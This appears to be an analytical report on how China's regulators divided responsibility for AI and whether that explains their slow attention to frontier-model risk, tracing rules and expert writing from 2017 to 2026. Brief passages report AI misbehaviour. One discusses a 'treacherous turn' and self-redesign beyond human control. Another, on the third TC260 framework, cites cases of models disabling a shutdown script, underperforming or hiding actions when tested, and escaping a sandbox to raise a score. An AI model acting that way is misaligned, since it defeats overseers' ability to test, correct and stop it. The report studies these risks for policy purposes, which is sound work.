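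| Rules | Filing about the model | Check before training | Test for dangerous abilities | Accident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, data and privacy laws | No | Privacy assessment, for some uses of personal data | No | Hacking and data leaks |
| Online content and audiovisual rules, 2020 | No | No | No | Illegal content |
| Recommendation algorithm rules, March 2022 | Yes, for a public service that can sway opinion or mobilise people | No | No | Illegal content |
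| Ethics opinions, March 2022 | Only for research on a high-risk list still to come | Ethical risk assessment; committee approval if the work involves humans or laboratory animals | No | Breaches of research ethics |
| Ethical principles and norms, joint algorithm guidance | No binding duty | Advice to researchers to check their own work | No | Advice to prepare for emergencies |
| CAICT certificates | No | No | No; voluntary tests of other qualities | No |

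At the planning stage, only the ethics opinions would have mattered much. Under them, the academy would probably have needed an ethics committee and a risk assessment, but not the committee's approval for the project. The opinions also gave assessors no reason to ask whether the model might help someone build a weapon.

Once the model was trained, the academy could have used it in its own laboratory indefinitely without telling the cyberspace regulator. No rule required the academy to find out what the model could do.

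Most of the duties would have begun when the public gained access. If Sogou had used Wu Dao to write answers to search queries, it would have had to file with the registry soon after the launch, because the recommendation rules cover algorithms that generate content. Those rules and a 2018 document from the regulator would both have required a security assessment. Sogou would also have had to keep illegal material out of the answers, and anyone who posted a realistic video of Hua Zhibing might have had to label it.

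The academy would probably have had to report a cybersecurity incident if hackers had stolen the model. Sogou would have had to delete and report any banned political material it found in the answers. But the academy's engineers would have had no clear duty to tell anyone if they had discovered that the model could write working attack software.

The 2022 rules on synthetic media took effect about six weeks too late to apply to this example. As the supplier of Sogou's model, the academy itself would have had to file and to review its algorithm periodically. The detailed rules for ethics review came even later, as Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*.

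GLM-130B's release exposed another gap in the rules. Its developers let anyone download the weights, or trained parameters, and compressed the model enough to run on four high-end gaming graphics cards. A person who ran it at home was not providing an online service and did not have to file anything, so a rule aimed at services could not cover most of the copies in circulation.

These gaps did no known harm. A model that could not stay on a simple topic such as cats was unlikely to help an attacker much, so the lack of a test was less reckless in 2022 than it would have been a few years later. But the same rules would have applied to a far more capable model.

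### Early Chinese writing on severe risk

The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, who disagreed about whether to build very advanced systems. In January 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua argued in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, that researchers should not actively pursue human-level AI, partly because of its dangers. Huang Tiejun replied in the next issue that people could not confine themselves to narrow AI, because nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence.

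The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further in an essay that treated superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to humanity's existence and proposed minimum safety conditions for it. The ChinAI newsletter presented the essay as *The Bostrom of China*, comparing Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known. Zhao's academy belongs to the State Council, but his essay led to no known rule.

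On 25 May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the clearest early statement from an institution on long-term AI risks. Zeng Yi was the lead drafter. Under "long-term planning", the *Principles* encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They also called for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

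The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched the Beijing AI Principles with Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The principles, which included a passage on superintelligence, were more substantial than the OECD's recent ones but still lacked concrete steps, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019). The principles gave no organisation money or a deadline for the research.

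Three weeks later the science ministry's expert committee published its own principles, which included the clause on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Zeng and Huang sat on that committee, so they probably brought the idea from the academy, though the committee's principles did not mention superintelligence. Zeng told China Daily that many AI engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work, and that education was the key to putting the principles into practice.

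Two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science were more critical of existing policy. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, called human-level AI a major future risk and argued that current governance would largely fail to contain it, partly because ethical constraints and companies' self-regulation, the two methods on which the science ministry's principles depended, were weak. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, argued that humanity's defences against dangerous technologies in general had serious gaps and that governments needed new ways to make decisions. Both articles came out of a small project at the institute, and neither is known to have led to an official measure.

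### The 2021 paper on general AI

The most important Chinese text on the subject from this period is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Its seven authors included Huang and Gao Wen, the head of Peng Cheng Laboratory. The paper states that if a sufficiently advanced AI began to improve itself rapidly, the default result would be certain catastrophe. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had helped draft the 2017 national plan, funded the work.

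They named three sources of danger:

- people cannot interpret how the models reach their decisions;
- algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and hackers can exploit them;
- a system with a will of its own could redesign itself until humans no longer understood or controlled it.

Liu and colleagues borrowed from Bostrom the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system obeys people but stops once it becomes powerful enough. This makes testing much harder, because a developer can watch an early version behave well for months without learning how a more capable version will behave. They concluded that judging such systems by their behaviour might fail.

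Their remedies included research on interpretability, external monitoring that could interrupt a system's actions, and common safety standards. They also wanted to shape what the system was trying to do, and reviewed four ways of doing this:

- **Direct rules** tell the system what it may do, but nobody can write rules for every situation. A system with the goal of keeping people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles.
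- **Limited ambition** means giving the system a final goal of staying within set bounds.
- **Augmentation** starts with an agent that already has good motives and makes it more intelligent, though its motives may change along the way.
- **Indirect rules** give the system a procedure for working out the right standards itself.

Liu and colleagues wrote that China lagged behind leading foreign work on the safety of general AI, and that its universities and companies concentrated on development and paid little attention to safety. They proposed international cooperation, more trained specialists and further policy discussion, but did not suggest a law or name an agency to take charge.

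Two of the people who warned most clearly about general AI were close to the country's largest models. Huang was the first head of BAAI, which announced Wu Dao 2.0 on 1 June 2021, the same day the journal put *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* online. Gao co-wrote the paper on ERNIE 3.0 Titan that December.

Liu and colleagues do not seem to have connected general AI with language models. They expected it to come from machines modelled closely on the brain, which might take another 20 years of research, and they contrasted these machines with the artificial neural networks then in wide use. Their paper did not mention language models, although BAAI had unveiled the first version of Wu Dao the month before they submitted it.

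The same issue of the journal carried *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) under the same project heading. The paper called for major new facilities, including a system that would simulate society on a large scale to study attacks on public opinion. The project on AI *anquan* thus covered both superintelligence and control of online content, and its plans for content were more specific.

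### Knowledge and power

Official documents contain fewer signs of concern. Besides the phrases in the 2017 plan and the science ministry's principles, the best evidence is CAICT's 2018 white paper on AI security. The white paper cites the Asilomar Principles, which call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI, so CAICT's staff knew of the idea even though they left it off their own list.

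Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that "AI safety" in China mostly meant content control until late 2022, when a growing number of senior experts with government connections began to call for action on catastrophic risks. Their account fits official policy well, but the 2021 paper shows that at least a few such experts had raised the subject earlier. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also dates the main change to 2023, saying in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion took off after ChatGPT. Concordia AI's October 2023 survey, summarised in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, found that China had powerful tools for governing AI but was not yet using them to address risks from frontier models.

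Some people in China knew about severe risk even though there were no rules on it. Among them, Zhao, Wang and Liu Yidong had no power to make policy. Zeng had a little more influence through the science ministry's committee, which could give advice but not order a test.

Huang and Gao had more power than the others. Either could probably have started research on dangerous AI abilities at his own institution without waiting for a ministry. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, at the session where Xi called for the technology to be safe and controllable. What he told them about risk is not public. The two men more likely did not start such research because they expected general AI to come from brain-like machines than because they lacked authority.

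The science ministry is the clearest case of a body that had been warned about the risks of more advanced AI but had other priorities. Its own committee had recommended research on these risks, and the ministry could have funded this through its research programmes. Its officials gave more attention to employment, ethics and privacy, and in 2017 a vice-minister had predicted strong AI around 2050.

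The cyberspace regulator is harder to judge. It had the strongest legal powers over any public service built on these models, but no known document from before 2023 shows its officials discussing loss of control or dangerous abilities. They may not have known about these risks, or they may have considered them remote or someone else's job.

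## Whether the division of remits explains the neglect of frontier risk

The division of remits could have led Chinese officials to neglect frontier-model risk, because no agency had both a reason to look for dangerous abilities in general models and the power to act on what it found. The cyberspace regulator led all the binding rules on AI, but the Party had built it to control online content, so it chose to address problems of public opinion, such as news feeds and fake videos. The science ministry was closest to the researchers who trained large models, but it could influence them only through grants, principles and ethics committees. The industry ministry's institutes knew how to test AI, but they tested it one product at a time.

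Sheehan came close to this argument in 2023. He wrote that controlling online content was the regulator's reason for existing, which made it a logical leader for the first rules on algorithms, and that the science ministry's focus on research made it less suited to the job. But he did not claim that a different division of labour would have produced rules on frontier models. If it would have, four things should be true:

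- Agencies with different remits saw different harms in the same technology.
- Their tests and thresholds came from their earlier work.
- The people who understood severe risk had no power to act on it.
- Official attention to severe risk grew only after somebody changed the remits.

The agencies did see different harms. When the face-swapping app Zao appeared in 2019, the industry ministry asked about data and fraud, while the cyberspace regulator wrote rules on fake news and rumours. The agencies also reused old tests. For example, the regulator required companies to register algorithms that could sway public opinion, a test it had already applied to online platforms.

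The evidence on who knew about severe risk from AI is mixed. Most of the Chinese writers who warned about it before 2023 had no power over policy, but Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen headed important laboratories. Evidence from after 2022 is needed to tell whether attention to the risk grew only after the remits changed.

### Other explanations

The Party worried about controlling information long before any ministry had a remit for AI. Its main newspaper attacked Toutiao's algorithm a year before the cyberspace regulator is known to have punished the app. If the regulator's remit came from this worry, giving the job to another ministry might have changed little. The best evidence for this is the science ministry's 2021 draft on research ethics, which put "societal security" ahead of human life and health.

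The Party's preoccupation with control explains the choice of what to regulate better than it explains the details of the rules. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025), a report for the LeidenAsiaCentre, says that ministries have a lot of discretion in turning the leadership's broad goals into rules, so it probably did matter which agency drafted them. A preoccupation with control also gives the Party a reason to worry about frontier models. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that an AI that escaped human control would have escaped the Party's control too.

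A second explanation is that leaders had a narrow picture of AI. According to Singer and Sheehan, in the late 2010s they understood it mainly through particular uses, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation. Documents from the time support this. The industry ministry set targets for eight kinds of product, and a vice-minister of science told reporters that experts did not expect strong AI until about 2050. Officials who thought this way had no reason to propose rules on frontier models, whichever ministry they worked for.

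The narrow picture of AI explains why all three bodies neglected the subject, including the two that did not have to worry about online content. It is less convincing for 2021 and 2022, when state media had reported on Wu Dao 2.0 and the science ministry's committee had asked for research on the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". But officials who did not connect language models with severe risk were making the same mistake as some of the country's best-informed experts. The 2021 paper on general AI predicted that the danger would come from brain-like machines.

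Singer and Sheehan mainly argue that the leadership tightens control when Chinese technology looks strong, and uses technology to promote growth when it looks weak. Between 2020 and late 2022, many people in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. These conditions favored strict regulation, and the government fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars and wrecked the for-profit tutoring industry.

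This helps to explain why binding rules arrived when they did, but a confident leadership could just as easily have ordered tests of Wu Dao. The dates also don't quite fit the explanation. The cyberspace regulator wrote its first rules on deepfakes and recommendations in late 2019, before the crackdown began. The Central Committee asked for full regulations in December 2020, at the end of a year when growth fell to 2.3 percent.

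Comparison with other countries is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that the division of remits explains the neglect of frontier risk. Britain and the United States divide authority very differently from China, yet they too set up AI safety institutes only after ChatGPT. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe these as new government organisations that test models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. An institute's founding date is a rough measure of attention, since a government can study a danger without one, but the timing suggests that work on severe risks had little institutional support elsewhere either.

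The United States had no agency with settled responsibility for frontier models in mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on planned US-China talks on AI. The Commerce Department's testing centre had the most expertise but could not stop a company from releasing a model. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary classified tests of models' cyberattack abilities. Expertise and authority over models can therefore be separated without a division of labour like China's.

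Before 2023 these explanations all predict the same thing, so evidence from that period cannot easily separate them. After ChatGPT their predictions differ.

| Explanation for the neglect | What it predicts after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Division of remits | The content regulator continues to ignore severe risk until somebody changes its job |
| The Party's worry about information | Content comes first in any new rule, whichever body leads |
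| Leaders' narrow picture of AI | Several bodies take up severe risk as general models improve |
| Confidence and growth | Rules loosen while China feels behind, and tighten when it recovers |

### The generative AI rules of 2023

ChatGPT appeared when China's leaders had other reasons to feel weak. Economic growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the chips needed to train large models. If confidence and growth drive policy, the government should have loosened its rules at once.

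The cyberspace regulator published very strict draft rules in April 2023. Companies would have had to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and ensure that their models produced true and accurate content, and no developer of language models could promise either. The draft also repeated earlier duties to reflect socialist values and file with the algorithm registry.

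Different parts of the cyberspace regulator seem to have written the 2023 draft and the two earlier regulations, which Sheehan attributes to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau and the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law respectively. The technology, the economy and the drafting office had all changed, but the regulator still treated AI mainly as a source of content. This is some of the best evidence that its remit mattered.

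The draft met unusually strong opposition. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes. Companies lobbied more quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, appeared in July 2023 and included many of the scholars' suggestions. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, signed second, after the cyberspace regulator and ahead of five other ministries and agencies.

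The NDRC ranked high because, according to Sheehan, the leadership apparently asked it after ChatGPT's release to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, although nobody announced this. He has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group on AI but cannot confirm it, and he does not know how well the coordination works. Attempts to make agencies assess how new rules would affect the economy, especially business confidence, also reflected the NDRC's growing role.

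The rule became easier on industry after the NDRC, which is responsible for growth, joined the process. That fits a modest version of the argument about remits. But the leaders' priorities had already changed, which is why they turned to the NDRC, so the new division of labour was as much a result of that change as a cause of the softer rule. The change also affected how strict the rule was, not which dangers it covered. In Singer and Sheehan's account, the dispute was about how much to burden companies and did not involve dangerous capabilities.

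The detailed tests were even more clearly the work of a content regulator. TC260's draft security standard of October 2023 would have limited the share of objectionable material in training data. Special teams from the cyberspace regulator also audited companies' models, focusing heavily on how often they gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions.

By then the regulator had known about ChatGPT for almost a year and could see that it was dealing with general-purpose models, but it still judged them by the percentage of unwanted material in their training data and outputs. That measure suits offensive content, where a government can tolerate an occasional bad answer, but it is a poor way to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a single set of working instructions may be enough.

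Companies got through the system faster over time, filing 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan offer a plausible reason for the slight easing of control. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does not spread like a viral post. Officials who judged systems by their influence on public opinion could reasonably conclude that chatbots were less threatening than news feeds, but a chatbot's influence on public opinion has no bearing on whether it could help an attacker.

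### The science ministry after 2023

The 2023 reorganisation moved the science ministry closer to the top leadership. The Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission, with Ding Xuexiang of the Politburo Standing Committee as chair, and made the ministry the commission's office. The ministry gave up some lesser duties, such as agricultural science, and was to concentrate on strategy, reforming the research system and "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on other countries.

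This could have made it the natural body to handle frontier-model risk. One sign of that was Beijing's decision to send Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology who had been an AI scientist, to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The choice is not strong evidence of a settled responsibility, because Chinese leaders believed that Britain had invited them at the last minute, and for the Paris summit in February 2025 they sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier who oversees the industry ministry. Sheehan suggests that the change may reflect the Paris meeting's different emphasis and China's greater interest in it.

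At home the science ministry, which has the best claim to understand severe risk, became less involved in regulation. It advises the leadership on where AI is going, but any warnings it has given about loss of human control are private. Official attention to severe risk grew nonetheless. If the division of remits explained the neglect, that attention should have fallen.

### The contest over a safety institute

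In May 2024 the United States and China held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. The science ministry, the NDRC, the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry joined the Chinese delegation, but the foreign ministry led it. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss AI safety, the Chinese had other priorities, and the talks stalled. China had no obvious body to send for a technical discussion of frontier models.

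Pressure to create a Chinese AI safety institute came partly from abroad. The US government was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts then pressed the government to set one up. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior Party officials that sets economic and social policy, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system".

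Ministries debated the idea through the late summer and autumn. Sheehan heard that they competed over who would own the new institute. The government chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started work on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the association appeared in the summit's official list of side events as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute, and that its website was only in English. Sheehan writes that he and others have heard it comes under the NDRC.

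The association mainly represents China in discussions abroad. Singer and colleagues find that it does not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two industry ministry institutes, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter had done little on AI. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the association as having leading experts but facing obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

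Rivalry between ministries may explain why China ended up with a loose network. Singer and colleagues suggest that a network let the government avoid choosing a winner and keep its options open, and the two explanations could both be true. They also think the government backed the network mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Several parts of the government wanted responsibility for frontier-model risk in 2024, but no agency is known to have sought it before 2023. The agencies' remits do not explain why this responsibility had become attractive.

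CAICT, the Beijing academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, all members of the association, have tested models on subjects ranging from outputs that damage China's image to whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT was under the industry ministry both when it certified facial recognition systems in 2021 and when it began to test for dangerous abilities, so its place in the bureaucracy cannot have been the main obstacle to such testing.

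Singer and Sheehan report that around the time of the association's launch, 16 companies also announced safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* puts the number at 17.

### Extreme risk in the cyberspace regulator's frameworks

The cyberspace regulator is the most important test of the argument about remits, which implies that a body built to control content would ignore severe risk. The regulator began gathering technical advice on AI security soon after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 its cybersecurity centre, CNCERT, started a committee on the subject with the Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, which had 58 member organisations by early 2025, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek.

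The regulator's standards committee, TC260, released its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gives the framework's purpose as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and building agreement among governments, companies and researchers. A year later, TC260 and CNCERT published a second version that covered extreme risks much more fully.

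The second framework covers nearly thirty risks, from job losses to emotional dependence on chatbots. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and advises developers to remove sensitive material on these subjects from training data. An appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first and suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" to stop a system in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of existential risks one of the most important changes.

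Some of the remedies were weak. The drafters warned that open models, which anyone can download and alter, make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. Their technical remedy was to assess more carefully how security flaws pass from one model to another, which would do little to stop a criminal.

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week, as reported in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters describe cases from industry reports in which models:

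- disabled a shutdown script and continued working after a user told them to stop;
- performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, when they detected a test;
- broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The drafters also discuss AI systems that improve themselves, and ask whether humans could lose control of the technology's speed and direction. Huang, Gao and their colleagues had described a similar danger in 2021. The framework calls for research into common rules for catastrophic risks and for keeping AI "always under human control", a phrase that the science ministry's expert committee had used in its 2021 norms.

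The cyberspace regulator oversaw this work while continuing to control online content. The third framework still lists illegal output among its risks, and Sheehan and Singer did not expect content control to lose its central place in binding rules. The regulator took up extreme risk without needing a new remit. The clearest change to its formal responsibilities came in 2023, when the new National Data Administration, under the NDRC, took over part of its role in data policy.

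So the prediction that attention would grow only after the remits changed was wrong. Models had become far more capable, and experts close to the government had begun to warn about catastrophic risks. Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. These developments fit much better with the explanation that leaders had a narrow picture of AI, because once officials could see what general models did, a regulator with a content remit could worry about them too.

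### What survives of the argument

A defender of the argument could reply that the frameworks are only advice. Companies must register services that might sway opinion, test them before release and keep forbidden material out of their answers, but the frameworks do not require anyone to test for loss of control. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), agrees that the third framework is not mandatory, though regulators can judge companies against it.

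The order in which TC260 turned its advice into standards also suggests that the old remit still mattered. In January 2025 it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first framework. By October some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. The regulator had required such labels since its 2019 rules on audio and video, so it knew what it wanted. Nobody had comparable experience with tests for loss of control, and the science of measuring such risks was immature everywhere.

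But economic priorities could also explain why the frameworks are not binding. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the third framework. The United States also relies on voluntary tests, though it has no content regulator of this kind.

It is therefore hard to argue that the division of remits kept China from attending to frontier-model risk. The remits had a narrower effect, influencing which dangers got binding rules first and what officials measured. The registry question about public opinion, the limit on objectionable data and the audits of sensitive answers all came from a body whose main experience was in controlling content.

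Even the form of the tests has begun to change. Under the second framework, officials would grade the risk of an AI system by its level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The scale of use resembles the regulator's old concern with reach, but the regulator had not graded recommendation algorithms by their intelligence. Ten days after the framework appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this grading into a formal standard. It has also set up a working group on AI safety and security, WG9, which Sheehan expects to become important in how the government deals with frontier risk.

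The content remit may even have left China better prepared to test models for dangerous abilities. The regulator now has a system for testing models before release, and companies are used to obeying it, so officials could add these tests without building a new agency. This is one reason Sheehan recommends the regulator and its subordinate bodies as the best partners for any American discussion of mandatory tests for frontier models.

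Much of the evidence for these judgements comes from a few people. Sheehan wrote or co-wrote most of the studies that trace the rules to their origins, partly from conversations with unnamed advisers who helped draft the rules. Singer and colleagues relied on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. Qiao-Franco and van Beek give a similar account of the ministries, but they cite Sheehan's work, so their agreement is not fully independent. Sheehan calls parts of his 2026 guide informed speculation, because outsiders cannot easily see turf wars between ministries.

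The claims that the NDRC had a coordinating role and that agencies competed over the safety institute depend most on private accounts from Sheehan's contacts. If those contacts were mistaken, the case for rivalry between agencies would be much weaker. The finding that the cyberspace regulator took up extreme risk is more secure because it rests on frameworks that anyone can check.

### The bodies in late 2026

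None of the bodies has quite the same position in AI policy that it had before 2023.

| Body | Before 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace regulator | Led binding rules on feeds and synthetic media | Leads most binding AI rules and mandatory testing; guides TC260's work on extreme risk |
| Science ministry | Led on the 2017 plan and AI ethics | Advises the leadership on science and funds major projects; has little direct part in AI rules |
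| Industry ministry | Promoted and tested products | Leads on industrial uses of AI and on AI ethics review |
| NDRC | Built computing infrastructure | Coordinates AI policy, though not officially; leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |

The cyberspace regulator is also close to the top leadership. It serves a Party commission that Xi used to chair and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs. The NDRC has links to several senior leaders, including He Lifeng, a vice-premier who used to run it. Qiao-Franco and van Beek predicted in April 2025 that economic worries would make the science and industry ministries more prominent. The industry ministry did gain responsibility for AI ethics, but the larger coordinating role stayed with the NDRC.

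Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) reports that they have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic warn about, including powerful models escaping human control.

No single body is in charge of those preparations. Asia Society concluded in mid-2026 that Beijing still lacked an evaluator with clear authority over frontier risk. The Ministry of State Security has since shown interest in that role. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), its minister, Chen Yixin, calls for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The ministry is an intelligence service and already takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities.
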